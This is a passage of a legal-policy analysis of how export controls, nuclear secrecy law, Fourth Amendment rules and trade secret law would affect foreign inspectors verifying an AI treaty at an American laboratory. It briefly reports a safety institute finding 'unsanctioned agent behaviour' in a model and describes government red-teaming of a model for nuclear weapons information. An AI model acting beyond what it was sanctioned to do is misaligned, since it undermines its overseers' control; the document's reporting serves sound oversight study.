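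Legion dropped the suit after Anthropic restored access, so the court never decided the point. In Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, one of Legion's lawyers said the case had been about whether an agency could shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". A restriction that lasts less than three weeks is hard to challenge, because the case is likely to lose its purpose before a judge rules on the merits. An inspectorate that lost access during a visit would have the same problem.

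### Whether using a model is an export

In three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS advised that remote use of software is not an export. The opinions are still on its website, and companies rely on them widely. The June letter, by contrast, treated access through an API, the channel by which customers' software sends questions to a model, as a "release" of the model. If that is correct, an inspector who types one question into a controlled model has received controlled technology, even if she has never seen its code.

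The main evidence against the government's position is the Remote Access Security Act, which BIS supported but Congress had not passed by November 2026. It would amend the Export Control Reform Act so that BIS could regulate remote access to items under the EAR. According to Mayer Brown's article, the bill suggests that BIS needs more authority to do this. The bill isn't conclusive evidence, since legislatures sometimes pass laws to clarify an existing power rather than create a new one. But the bill and three contrary opinions from BIS itself make the government's position the harder one to defend.

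However, BIS gave its advice when remote software meant things like spreadsheets and engineering tools. Unlike a user of accounting software, someone who queries a model that is good at hacking can obtain the dangerous part of it one answer at a time, without the weights. Mayer Brown suggests a narrower reading of the letter along these lines, in which BIS was trying to control offensive output rather than claim jurisdiction over AI models in general. That reading would help inspectors little, because a safety test consists largely of trying to draw out dangerous answers.

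The November rule regulates remote access through the hardware. It does not say that logging in to a computer is an export, but BIS considers a data centre to "transfer" its chips when it begins to put them to a prohibited use. Chips that have not moved can therefore need a licence because of who now uses them remotely. Holland & Knight note that the control can extend to a data centre whose customer provides models to a Chinese company, so the regulations now cover access to models indirectly. The old advice still seems to hold for an inspector who queries a model inside an American laboratory.

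### The UK institute's access

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, is the closest existing comparison to a foreign inspectorate because it regularly tests American models. According to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, the institute published tests of an early version of Mythos in April 2026. Mythos was the first model to complete the institute's 32-step simulated network attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. In the weeks before 9 June, the institute helped look for weaknesses in Fable 5's safeguards.

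The institute did this work with the companies' agreement, since it has no statutory power to demand a model. The work seems to have needed no US licence, because BIS was not enforcing ECCN 4E091 and had advised publicly that remote use is not an export.

The letter of 12 June changed the American half of this arrangement because it applied to foreign persons of every country, including governments. To keep testing either model, the institute would have needed a licence or an exemption, and the only exemption for outside organisations that Anthropic described went to US bodies. Anthropic did not mention in either of its statements what happened to the institute's access during the 18 days. BIS does not publish individual licences, so officials may have given permission privately.

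Testing resumed afterwards, still on a voluntary basis. The institute later published findings of "unsanctioned agent behaviour" in Mythos 5, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, and it tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release. But Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without letting the institute test it first, although the Financial Times reported that comparable American organisations had access. Anthropic did not publicly explain the decision. Later that month, Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, cited reports that the institute would not get to test new models from either company, and counted this as Anthropic's second refusal in a month.

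No published export control covered Mythos 5.1. A legal prohibition blocked the institute in June, but in September Anthropic did not hand over the model. After the first refusal, TNW suggested that it might be a single decision and not a policy, which looks less likely if there has been a second. Either way, an export licence would not have helped the institute, because it had no legal power to make Anthropic let it test the model.

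RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* contrasts ad hoc access of this kind with Articles 91 and 92 of the EU's AI Act, which empower the European AI Office to request information from developers and evaluate their general-purpose models, if necessary through independent experts. These powers would have been of limited use on 12 June, because a European demand does not cancel an American licence requirement. A laboratory subject to both would have had to obtain a licence quickly or disobey one government.

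### What an inspector faces today

The control list has had no entry for the weights of general-purpose AI models since 19 November 2026. Unless a model has a military or other specialised feature, its weights are probably EAR99, like the laboratory's training code.

| What the inspector receives | ECCN 4E091, if BIS had enforced it | The June letter, for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Today, without a letter |
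|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to remote queries | Not covered | Licence for every foreign person | No licence, on BIS's older advice |
| Answers to tests in the building | Not covered | Licence for every foreign person | No licence, unless an answer contains controlled technology |
| A copy of the weights, sent abroad | Licence for every country, with an exception for some allied companies | Licence | No licence for most countries and recipients |
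| Weights trained abroad on US-controlled chips | Licence for every destination | Not covered | No special rule |

Sending a copy of the weights abroad still requires a licence if the recipient is on the Entity List or the destination is embargoed. Section 744.22 also applies, even without a letter, if the laboratory knows that an item is going to a military intelligence user in one of the named countries, so an inspector on loan from Chinese military intelligence could not have the weights. A civilian scientist from Shanghai probably could, even though she would need a licence to take home the design documents for the chips that trained them. It seems very unlikely that any US administration would let her leave with a frontier model, and the quickest way to prevent it would be to issue a letter.

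A letter could stop an inspection in an afternoon without mentioning inspectors. The June letter was about hacking, but if the six inspectors had been in the building that evening to test Fable 5, they would have lost access to the model along with everyone else, and the laboratory's foreign engineers could not have demonstrated it to them. Under an agreement like the draft treaty, the other side would have had to decide, with no published text to consult, whether this was a genuine security measure or an excuse to end the visit.

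BIS has since given itself another power of this kind. WilmerHale reports that the November rule contains a new is-informed provision, which lets BIS tell individual companies that they need a licence to export "specified" items to certain persons or destinations. An is-informed letter binds only the company that receives it, and it cannot restrict published weights, because these are not subject to the EAR.

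BIS could instead specify in advance which models concern it. Mayer Brown suggests using the 0Y521 series, a category in which BIS can list an item temporarily while it works out a permanent control. BIS used it in January 2020 for software that analyses satellite images. An entry with published technical thresholds would at least let a laboratory and an inspectorate find out before a visit whether they needed a licence.

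Letters can also help inspectors. The 26 June letter restored access for named groups of foreigners within two weeks, and a secretary who wanted an inspection to go ahead could exempt the inspectors in the same way before they arrived. The exemption would last only until that secretary or a successor withdrew it, and making it secure would take an act of Congress.

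## Classified information and the nuclear arms treaties

A laboratory that wants to show a foreigner a file restricted by export law can apply for a licence. Classified information has no equivalent procedure. Before a foreign inspector can see it, the US government must declassify it, decide to disclose it to a particular foreign government or organisation, or make a kind of agreement that statute allows. A company that exports classified defence equipment needs a State Department licence as well as the government's decision to disclose.

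The U.S. Code's *Definitions*, part of a 1980 law on criminal trials, covers two kinds of classified information: information the government has decided to protect, and Restricted Data, a nuclear category that is secret from its creation. The president makes most of the rules for the first kind and can change them. Congress wrote the rules for Restricted Data into the Atomic Energy Act.

### Ordinary classified information

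Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in December 2009, sets the main rules for ordinary secrets. An official may classify information only if the government owns it, controls it or had it produced, and only if its disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security. A commercial laboratory's weights, code and logs normally fail the first condition, however powerful the model is, but a version that the company builds under a secret contract or trains on secret data can meet it.

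To see classified material, a person needs a security clearance, a signed nondisclosure agreement and a need to know the information for their work. With rare exceptions, only US citizens can get a clearance. The Indian inspector therefore loses the advantage that permanent residence gives her under export law. The head of the laboratory may also lack access if she has never obtained a clearance.

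US officials can share secrets with foreign governments and international organisations through a foreign-disclosure decision. For classified military information, a 1971 presidential policy requires them to find that the disclosure serves US foreign policy and military aims, that the recipient will protect the information about as well as the United States does, and that the expected benefit is at least equal to the value of the information. An inspectorate that reports to Beijing as well as Washington would have trouble meeting the condition on protection.

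Still, a president who wanted the inspection to succeed could change the order and the policy without asking Congress, and a successor could change them back just as easily.

### Where AI work is already secret

AI developers now do a good deal of work with government agencies that handle classified information. In June 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum, NSPM-11, that calls for the "rapid onboarding" of the most advanced models from several vendors, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the memorandum as a shift from cautious governance to fast adoption in defence and intelligence work.

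When officials copy a commercial model onto a classified network, its weights may stay the same as those in the company's data centre, but the officials' instructions to the model, the records of its use and any further training on secret data can all be classified. Inspectors at the company could therefore test the commercial version thoroughly without learning what has happened to the copy.

Government test results can be classified too. An executive order of 2 June 2026, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, directed agencies to set up a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Agencies share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a laboratory might receive the full results, a summary or only the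 decision on whether its model is covered. Inspectors under a treaty that limited dangerous capabilities would want the full results, but the laboratory might not have them.

Testing AI models for nuclear weapons information involves more restrictive rules. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy that maintains the US nuclear stockpile, began testing Anthropic's Claude models in April 2024. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reports that Anthropic believes this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment. The testers tried to get the model to reveal information that could help someone build a nuclear weapon.

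The two sides then had to turn what the testers had learned into a safeguard the company could run. According to Anthropic, NNSA wrote a list of warning signs at a classification level that let it share them with the company's staff. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, a program that sorts nuclear conversations into worrying and harmless ones. They tested it on several hundred artificial prompts because the company could not share its users' conversations and NNSA could not share everything it knew. The classifier caught 94.8 per cent of the worrying prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones.

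These are Anthropic's own preliminary figures, and the classifier later wrongly flagged some real conversations about events in the Middle East. The method matters more to inspectors than the score, because a government wrote a less secret version of its knowledge that people without access to the original could use. But Anthropic did not say that the list was unclassified, and even if NNSA may give it to an American company, it might not be allowed to give it to a Brazilian inspector.

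Deseret News (2026) describes a bill, the ATOMIC Act, that would have the Energy Department's national laboratories test the largest developers' models for nuclear risks before release. Its sponsors promise to protect the companies' trade secrets. The bill would produce more test results that a treaty inspector could not read, unless the laboratories also wrote shareable versions.

### Restricted Data

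The U.S. Code's *Definitions* for the Atomic Energy Act count as Restricted Data "all data concerning" three subjects:

- the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons
- the production of special nuclear material, chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium
- the use of that material to produce energy

The category excludes only data that the government has declassified or removed from it. It applies no matter who owns the information, which is why lawyers call this information "born secret". On the government's reading of the Act, a private physicist who works out a new weapon design at home has created a secret that she may not freely pass on.

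The Atomic Energy Act makes it a crime, punishable by up to life imprisonment, to communicate Restricted Data with intent to injure the United States or give an advantage to any foreign nation. A person who only has reason to believe that the data will be used in that way can receive up to ten years. A laboratory director who showed Restricted Data to a Chinese inspector would not intend to harm the United States, but a prosecutor could argue that she had reason to believe it would give China an advantage.

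The Energy Department can declassify Restricted Data that it could publish "without undue risk" to national defence. The Defense Department must agree if the data mainly concern the military use of weapons, and the president settles any disagreement. Declassification is of little use for inspection because it makes the information available to everyone, and NNSA tests AI models to keep some of that information from spreading.

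### Could a model be born secret?

*AI "Born Secret"?*, by the Princeton researchers Zhang and Henderson, argues that a model that explains how to build a nuclear bomb "may well" be communicating Restricted Data, and that this could be true even if the model assembled its answer entirely from public sources.

Their main authority is the 1979 case *United States v. Progressive*. Howard Morland, a journalist, had used interviews and public documents to piece together how a hydrogen bomb works, and *The Progressive* magazine planned to publish his article. The government argued that the article was dangerous because nobody had previously disclosed its concepts together. A federal judge temporarily barred publication. A language model similarly combines scattered facts for anyone who asks.

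The case is weaker support than it first appears. The government dropped it later that year, after other publications printed similar information, so no appeal court decided whether the born-secret rule violates the constitutional right to free speech. Zhang and Henderson accept that the ruling does not bind other courts. Much basic weapons physics is also declassified and therefore excluded from the rule, so a model that repeats it reveals nothing restricted. However, the judge seems to have inferred the publisher's guilty knowledge from the danger of the article. If other courts did the same, a developer's public warnings about nuclear risk could count against it.

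The argument about weights is more speculative. Zhang and Henderson suggest that published weights might be born secret if people could retrieve nuclear information from them. If a company keeps the weights private and filters the answers, they think perhaps only the outputs would be restricted. This distinction makes sense for the offence of communicating secrets, since a good filter prevents the communication. It fits the definition of Restricted Data less well, because that definition depends on what the data concern, and a filter doesn't change what the weights contain.

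If a court did treat private weights as Restricted Data, most of the laboratory's engineers would be working with nuclear secrets without a clearance. That would be so disruptive that the government has a strong reason not to argue for that reading. But a copy of the weights sent to an inspectorate would not include the company's filters, so even on Zhang and Henderson's narrower view it would raise the same problem as publication. Testing the model on the laboratory's premises, with the filters on, is safer for the laboratory but less informative for inspectors, who may want to know what the model can do without the filters.

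*Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock et al., 2024) places the Atomic Energy Act in its "somewhat less promising" group of existing legal powers for governing AI, behind export control. The ATOMIC Act would give the born-secret view some support in statute, because its definition of an "AI nuclear incident" includes the generation of Restricted Data.

Congress could also apply the same approach to AI research. *Governing AI R&D* (2025), a legal study of how the United States might restrict dangerous AI, treats the Atomic Energy Act as a precedent for classifying such research. Such a law would help stop dangerous methods from spreading, but unless Congress added an exception, it would also classify the training code that all six inspectors may read today and bar them from seeing it.

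### When the United States may share nuclear secrets

Section 141 of the Atomic Energy Act, titled *Policy of Commission* in the U.S. Code, forbids exchanging Restricted Data with other nations except as section 144 allows. The ban lasts until an international arrangement establishes effective safeguards against the destructive use of atomic energy.

In section 144, which follows *Access to Restricted Data* in the U.S. Code, the exception in subsection (a) covers civilian matters such as reactors but excludes weapon design. Subsections (b) and (c) allow military sharing, including design information, but only with a partner that makes "substantial and material contributions" to mutual defence. Britain has received weapon information on this basis since 1958. This does not give the British inspector access, because she works for an international body and Britain may not pass the information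 to unauthorised people without US consent.

In October 1994, Congress added subsection (d), which does not require the other country to be an ally, so an adversary can qualify. It lets the president share the Restricted Data needed for common classification standards, "the verification of a treaty" or accounting for weapons and weapons material. The president must determine that sharing will promote the security interests of both countries and will not pose an unreasonable risk to those interests.

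Subsection (d) does not require the treaty to be about nuclear weapons. Read literally, it would let the United States show China the nuclear questions in a model's safety test if checking an AI treaty required it. Congress was clearly thinking about arms control with Russia when it wrote the provision, and a sceptical senator would ask why inspectors needed the questions rather than the result. A willing president could still try to use the provision this way.

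They are a poor fit for an international inspectorate. Subsection (d) refers to cooperation with "another nation", but the six inspectors work for an international organisation. A Chinese official sent by Beijing could in principle receive data that the United States could not give to a Canadian on the inspectorate's staff. Under export control, by contrast, the Canadian is much easier to admit.

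Any agreement under section 144 must also go through section 123. For an agreement under subsection (d), the secretary of energy or defence sends the proposed text to the president, who must approve it and find in writing that the agreement will not pose an unreasonable risk. The other country must promise not to pass Restricted Data beyond its own control without US consent. The agreement then goes to Congress for 60 days of continuous session, and the foreign affairs and armed services committees of both houses review it. It takes effect unless Congress enacts a joint resolution against it. Since the president can veto that resolution, opponents would in practice need two-thirds of both houses to block the agreement.

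Section 121 of the Atomic Energy Act, titled *Effect of international arrangements* in the U.S. Code, provides a way around these restrictions. Any provision of the Act that conflicts with a later international arrangement is "of no force or effect" for as long as the conflict lasts. The Act defines an international arrangement as a treaty or an international agreement approved by Congress. An agreement signed by the president alone would not qualify, nor would an ordinary agreement under section 123.

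An AI treaty that expressly required the disclosure of some Restricted Data to inspectors could therefore override the ban without a separate amendment, even if the inspectors worked for an international body. A general duty to cooperate with inspectors would less clearly conflict with the ban, so the drafters would have to name the data in the treaty, and few senators would want to vote for such a provision.

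### Inspectors at the gate

The nuclear arms treaties of the Cold War mostly set requirements that inspectors could check without learning how a warhead worked. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in December 1987, banned a whole class of ground-launched missiles. It let each side station up to 30 inspectors outside one of the other's missile plants for 13 years. American inspectors went to Votkinsk, in the Ural region, and Soviet inspectors went to Magna, Utah, where the Hercules company had made rocket motors for the Pershing II, one of the banned missiles.

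The inspectors monitored the Magna plant from July 1988 until 2001, working at its gate and around its perimeter. They could check any departing vehicle large enough to carry a banned missile stage. The treaty gave them no right to tour the production buildings or read the designs. Because a missile stage is several metres long, they could do their job by taking measurements and looking at the cargo.

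The treaty protected the warheads in the same way. Before destroying a missile, its owner could remove the nuclear device and the guidance system. The other side's inspectors could then watch the missile being destroyed, while the owner kept the most secret parts. Congress did not have to change the Atomic Energy Act, because nobody had asked to see weapon designs.

The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) of 1991 also limited the number of warheads on long-range missiles, so inspectors had to count them. The host could cover the warheads as long as inspectors could still see how many there were. Baker observes that the two states accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before inspections of long-range ones, where more was at stake. He found no known major failure in either treaty's verification system.

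The INF Treaty gave inspectors immunities modelled on those of diplomats. Under an AI agreement, similar immunities would protect an inspector from arrest over what she had learned, but they would not protect the laboratory that had shown it to her. They would also make it hard for the United States to enforce export law against her if she took that knowledge home.

The closest AI equivalent to the gate at Magna is the chip inventory, which inspectors can check without reading a model's code. But a laboratory can train a forbidden model without shipping out anything as large as a missile stage, and the model's weights can be sent over a network.

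### The agreement that Russia did not sign

After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States wanted to know how many warheads and how much weapons material Russia had, and was prepared to give something in return. In October 1992, Congress added a provision to section 142 that let the president publish Restricted Data about the US stockpile if the former Soviet states agreed to do the same. Two years later, Congress replaced it with section 144(d), which allowed the United States and Russia to exchange secrets about their stockpiles without publishing them.

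Some facts about the military use of nuclear weapons, such as stockpile numbers, are no longer Restricted Data but remain secret as defence information. Because of a change to section 142, reclassifying these facts does not make them available to inspectors. Under section 142(d), the United States may share them, like Restricted Data, only under an agreement that section 144(b) or (d) allows.

Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin agreed in September 1994 to exchange information about their stockpiles, and in May 1995 they called for an agreement to cover the secret data. The United States offered a draft. Russia broke off the talks later that year, saying it needed to review its policy, and the talks never resumed. Worsening relations and Russian agencies' reluctance to reveal their stockpiles probably contributed.

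Congress had authorised disclosure by statute before the talks failed, so American law cannot explain the failure. Such authorisation takes only a few paragraphs of law, but it does not make the other government want the exchange. An AI agreement would need both countries to change their secrecy rules, and each might wait for the other to go first.

### The Trilateral Initiative

In September 1996, the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites around the world, began a parallel effort called the Trilateral Initiative. They wanted IAEA inspectors to confirm, without seeing secret information about the objects they inspected, that plutonium and uranium removed from the two states' weapons programmes would not return to those programmes.

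Some of this material was still in the form of weapon components. Detailed radiation measurements of a component can reveal its mass, composition and perhaps its shape, all of which would be useful to a weapon designer. In the United States these measurements could be Restricted Data, and Russian secrecy law posed a similar obstacle. Section 144(d) did not let the United States share Restricted Data with the IAEA, because it covers sharing only with other nations.

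The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 was another barrier. Article I forbids the recognised nuclear powers to help any other state make nuclear weapons, and many IAEA inspectors come from those other states. Giving them weapon design information could have broken the treaty even if both governments had changed their domestic law.

The three parties therefore agreed that inspectors would see only the result of a test agreed in advance. A detector would measure a closed container, and a computer in a sealed enclosure would compare the readings with agreed limits. A light would then show the inspector, for example, whether the container held more than a set mass of weapons-grade plutonium. Engineers called this an information barrier. The host had to trust that the equipment leaked nothing, and the inspectors had to trust that nobody had rigged the light, which is difficult when only one side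 may look inside the equipment while it is working.

The parties ended the initiative in September 2002. They had demonstrated prototypes and drafted a model agreement, and the engineers had found a plausible way to comply with all of these laws. But neither state signed an agreement, so inspectors never used the system on classified material under a binding one.

Congress has kept the American rule strict since then. The U.S. Code's *Protection of certain information*, part of the law that implements a later agreement with the IAEA, does not permit anyone to disclose Restricted Data to the agency. The Code also bars the IAEA from inspecting the nuclear weapons laboratories until the energy secretary certifies to Congress that the visit will reveal no Restricted Data.

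### The test results

Secrecy law treats each safety test that the six inspectors asked to see according to who wrote it and what it was about.

| Test material | Likely status | What would let the inspectors see it |
|---|---|---|
| The company's own tests on non-nuclear subjects | Unclassified, unless done for secret government work | No permission under secrecy law |
| The government's tests of hacking ability | Classified | Declassification or a foreign-disclosure decision |
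| NNSA's nuclear questions and the model's answers | Probably Restricted Data in part | Declassification, or a treaty or congressionally approved agreement that requires disclosure |
| The company's own nuclear questions and the model's answers | Uncertain | Advice from the Energy Department first |

The last row is the most awkward for the head of the laboratory. Her staff may have written the questions from textbooks, without access to secrets, but the model's answer may still combine public facts in a new and dangerous way. She cannot reliably tell whether that answer is Restricted Data, because the guides that would settle the question may be classified. A sensible lawyer would tell her to withhold the whole nuclear section until the Energy Department had reviewed it.

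Nationality matters less here than it does under export control. None of the six members is entitled to read classified answers because of her nationality, and a disclosure decision would cover the whole inspectorate. The Non-Proliferation Treaty adds a difficulty for the Brazilian, Indian and Canadian members, whose countries it does not recognise as nuclear powers. But an exception for the Chinese, Russian and British members would hardly help, because they would take what they learned back to the same international office.

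U.S. law could also keep some inspectors from watching NNSA's tests at a nuclear weapons laboratory. Since April 2025, the U.S. Code's *Restrictions on access to national security laboratories by foreign visitors* has barred citizens and agents of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran from the non-public areas of these sites. The Canadian member could be barred too if she still holds Iranian citizenship. AIP reports that the Biden administration objected to an earlier version because it would "severely limit" work with Chinese and Russian experts on nonproliferation.

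The energy secretary can waive the ban, but must certify to Congress at least 30 days before the visit that it serves national security and will reveal no classified or Restricted Data. The ban also exempts IAEA inspections and treaty-based exchanges on nonproliferation, counterproliferation and counterterrorism. A treaty to stop AI models from spreading nuclear knowledge might qualify as nonproliferation, but one that only capped computing power probably would not. A visitor who qualified for this exception would still have no right to read Restricted Data.

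The Trilateral Initiative's approach suits this request better than most others. NNSA could run its secret questions on the model while inspectors confirmed that it was the declared one, and then report only whether the score exceeded an agreed limit. The government would first have to decide that the result was safe to reveal, since foreign governments would learn from a failing score which American model could help build a bomb.

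Inspectors would also need reason to believe that NNSA had asked hard questions and marked the answers honestly. They could try a shareable set of practice questions beforehand, much as Anthropic and NNSA used artificial prompts, but good results on the practice set would not prove that NNSA had run the secret test fairly. The head of the laboratory can hand over her company's unclassified results right away. For the classified results, she would have to refer the inspectors to the NSA and NNSA, which are not bound by the inspectors' confidentiality agreement with her.

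## Trade secret law and source-code clauses

Trade secret law lets a laboratory show inspectors its own material. It obstructs them mainly when the laboratory refuses, when the secret belongs to another firm, or when nobody would be held responsible for a leak.

### What the owner may show

In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984), the U.S. Supreme Court used an old definition of a trade secret: a formula, pattern, device or compilation of information that a business uses and that gives it a chance to gain an advantage over competitors who lack it. Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, the main federal statute today, the information must have economic value because others do not know it, and the owner must take reasonable measures to keep it secret. Training code, weights and unpublished test results can all qualify. A year of power records can also qualify if a competitor could use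 them to work out how large the next model will be. Chinese law applies much the same tests.

Trade secret law prohibits acquiring a secret by improper means, or disclosing or using it without consent, so a visit the company has authorised is not theft. Even economic espionage, the US federal crime of stealing a trade secret to benefit a foreign government, applies only to someone who acts without authorisation.

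The head of the laboratory still has to have visitors sign a confidentiality agreement before they read a file, because the Court noted in *Monsanto* that an owner who tells a secret to people with no duty of confidence loses the property right in it. If the company later sues a competitor for theft, the competitor could also argue that the company stopped taking reasonable measures to protect its code when it let a Russian official read it. Supervised reading, with a log of who opened what, would probably answer that argument. Leaving a copy with a foreign body that nobody can sue would be harder to defend.

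### Secrets that belong to someone else

The laboratory also holds chip makers' manuals, licensed data and its customers' files. A person who discloses another firm's secret, knowing that she received it in confidence, commits misappropriation under the 2016 Act. The owner can sue for an injunction and damages, plus extra damages of up to twice the loss if she acted wilfully.

Confidentiality agreements commonly let the recipient disclose what the law compels, often after warning the owner. This makes a voluntary inspection riskier for the recipient than a compulsory one. If a court orders the head of a laboratory to disclose a chip maker's manual, her contract probably protects her, but she is in breach if she discloses it merely because she agreed to cooperate. A request from an international body might not count as legal compulsion until Congress has turned the underlying international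 agreement into domestic law.

The laboratory could ask for permission in advance. This is feasible with a handful of chip makers but not with thousands of customers, whose text may be scattered through the logs. The laboratory would have to remove the customers' material or have a program analyze it instead of the inspectors.

### When the laboratory refuses

Congress could pass a law requiring companies to admit treaty inspectors, but the law would have to comply with the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which forbids unreasonable searches and protects business premises as well as homes. A treaty can override an earlier statute but not the Constitution.

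The leading case, *Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc.* (1978), began in Pocatello, Idaho, on 11 September 1975, when an inspector from OSHA, the federal workplace safety agency, asked to see the non-public area of an electrical and plumbing business. Nobody had complained about the firm, which had come up in the agency's selection process. The owner, Bill Barlow, asked whether the inspector had a warrant. He didn't, because the statute let inspectors enter without one. The U.S. Supreme Court held, by five votes to three, that the statute was unconstitutional insofar as it allowed inspections without a warrant.

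The warrant the majority had in mind is easy to get. The agency can get one without evidence of a violation by showing a judge that it picked the business under a general plan with neutral criteria, such as how often it wants to visit each type of workplace. It can also apply without telling the owner, which preserves surprise. The three dissenters would have allowed routine inspections without a warrant, and they did not think a judge could issue a warrant without probable cause.

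A judge would probably approve a routine visit under an AI agreement. If inspectors work through the chip register in rotation, that serves as the neutral plan. Approval is harder to get for a visit that China demands because it suspects cheating, since the judge would want specific evidence and China may not want to show an American court how it got its intelligence.

The scope of a search could cause more trouble than gaining entry. The U.S. Supreme Court observed that a warrant sets out for the owner what the inspector may look for, and that this matters particularly with documents. It rejected OSHA's claim that inspectors could review a broad range of company records without a warrant. The six inspectors want mostly documents, so a warrant to "search the training data" would have to specify what they were searching for.

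The government may not need a warrant to inspect businesses in closely regulated industries, such as liquor and firearms, because their owners chose a trade they knew officials would inspect. In *Donovan v. Dewey*, a 1981 case about a stone quarry, the U.S. Supreme Court held that this exception depends on how pervasive and regular the federal regulation is, rather than how old it is. AI developers could therefore qualify if Congress regulated them heavily enough. But in 2015 the Court said it had recognized only four such industries in 45 years, and it refused to add hotels.

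Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes that governments let companies accumulate large numbers of advanced chips only if they accept oversight. A laboratory that bought chips on those terms would be somewhat like a licensed gun dealer, whose business premises US officials can inspect without a warrant. Still, a warrant procedure adds so little burden that it would be odd to leave it out of an inspection law. A US official would probably have to serve the warrant and bring the inspectors in, since none of the six inspectors holds American office.

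### Paying for a lost secret

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property. Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million on the health, safety and environmental data that it gave the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to register its pesticides. The law let the agency use those data to judge other companies' applications and publish some of them. In *Monsanto*, the U.S. Supreme Court held that trade secrets are property under the Fifth Amendment, and that the result depended on what the government had promised when it received the data:

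- Before 22 October 1972, the law was silent about confidentiality, so disclosure took nothing from the company.
- From then until 30 September 1978, the law let companies mark their secrets and promised to protect them, so disclosure could be a taking.
- After that, the law said openly how the agency could use and disclose the data, so a company that submitted them had no claim.

Laboratories will ask for a promise of confidentiality before they accept an inspection law, and any legal claim they brought would rest on a breach of that promise. Congress could limit the cost of such claims by stating in advance what inspectors may report to other governments, but the laboratories would then oppose the bill more strongly.

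Such a warning would probably not be enough for AI. The Court stressed that Monsanto had submitted its data voluntarily, in exchange for permission to sell a product. In 2015 it refused to apply the same reasoning to raisin growers, because selling ordinary produce is not a special favour from the government. A US laboratory needs no federal licence to train a model. In 2002 a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that would have made tobacco companies hand over their ingredient lists for possible publication. A laboratory's best claim would concern code that it wrote and kept secret before any inspection law existed.

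Trade secret law does not let a laboratory block an inspection. The US Supreme Court ruled that Monsanto could not stop the EPA's programme as long as it could sue the government for compensation afterwards. If six inspectors read a file under a duty of confidence, the government has probably not yet taken the laboratory's property. The laboratory would have a claim once the method reached someone free to use it, and a judge would then have to price a secret whose value might lie in a few months' lead over a competitor. Congress created a special compensation scheme for chemical weapons inspections.

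In the pesticide law, Congress also barred the EPA from giving the data to representatives of foreign or multinational pesticide companies unless the original submitter agreed. An AI inspection law would have to let foreign inspectors see trade secrets without the developer's consent.

### Who answers for a leak

The U.S. Code's *Trade Secrets Act* makes it a crime for federal officers and employees to disclose company secrets that they learn at work. Offenders lose their jobs and face a fine, up to a year in prison, or both. According to *Protection Of Government Property*, a section of an archived U.S. Department of Justice manual for prosecutors, the first thing to prove is that the defendant was an officer or employee of the United States, and none of the six inspectors is one.

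The Act would cover an American official who escorted foreign inspectors, but only for disclosures "not authorized by law", and an inspection statute would authorise many disclosures. In *Monsanto* the Court said that the Act does not guarantee confidentiality. The Court had also held in 1979 that companies cannot sue under the Act, so they depend on prosecutors to enforce it. TRAC's *Disclosure of confidential information generally*, a page from a research group that tracks federal cases, listed two prosecutions in fiscal year 2026.

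Suing the inspectors is harder still. International bodies normally obtain immunity for their staff, so that a host government cannot harass them through its courts. Under a 1945 US law, employees of the organisations it covers are immune for acts within their official functions. A laboratory therefore cannot sue an inspector for describing a training method in her report. Her immunity probably would not cover selling the method to a competitor, but she may have left the country before the laboratory can sue. The organisation itself and foreign governments are usually immune too, with exceptions such as commercial activity.

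| Who discloses or uses the secret | Can the laboratory sue? |
|---|---|
| US official who escorts the team | Not under the Trade Secrets Act, though it may have a compensation claim against the United States |
| Inspector, in an official report | No, unless the organisation waives immunity |
| Inspector, for private gain | Perhaps, if a court finds that she acted outside her functions |
| Employee of a private evaluator | Yes, for breach of contract and misappropriation |
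| Competitor that receives the secret | Yes, if the laboratory can prove where it came from and find a court with jurisdiction |

For this reason alone, a private evaluator looks much safer to a company than an international civil servant. The company could still try to recover damages from the US government, but the government would reply that it had leaked nothing.

### Clauses that protect source code

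Some trade agreements limit what one government may demand from another country's software companies. Article 19.16 of the United States–Mexico–Canada Agreement (USMCA), in force since July 2020, bars each party from requiring access to source code, or to any algorithm expressed in it, as a condition for importing, distributing, selling or using foreign-owned software.

Article 14.17 of the CPTPP, a trade pact whose members include Japan, Canada and the United Kingdom, is similar but narrower. It protects only mass-market software, leaves out software for critical infrastructure and does not mention algorithms. The United States helped negotiate the clause for the pact's predecessor, which it left in 2017.

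American policy on these clauses has changed direction more than once. In October 2023 US trade officials withdrew their support for one in talks at the World Trade Organization, to leave Congress room to regulate technology companies. The second Trump administration brought the clauses back in bilateral deals. In October 2025, for instance, Malaysia agreed not to make American companies hand over source code as a condition of doing business there. Several deals from early 2026 use much the same template.

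The exceptions matter more to inspectors than the rule. USMCA lets a regulator or court demand source code for a specific investigation, inspection or legal proceeding, with safeguards against leaks. Under a note to the clause, the code keeps its trade secret status after this disclosure, which is the assurance an American laboratory would want from an inspection law. The CPTPP clause has no equivalent exception for regulators, so a government would have to rely on the pact's general exceptions, including the one for national security.

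These clauses are almost irrelevant to the inspection in the United States, because they protect foreign companies and the laboratory is American. The United States and China have no such clause with each other, although their trade deal of January 2020 forbids each from pressuring the other's companies to transfer technology. Also, a duty to admit inspectors wherever large-scale training takes place is not a condition of selling software.

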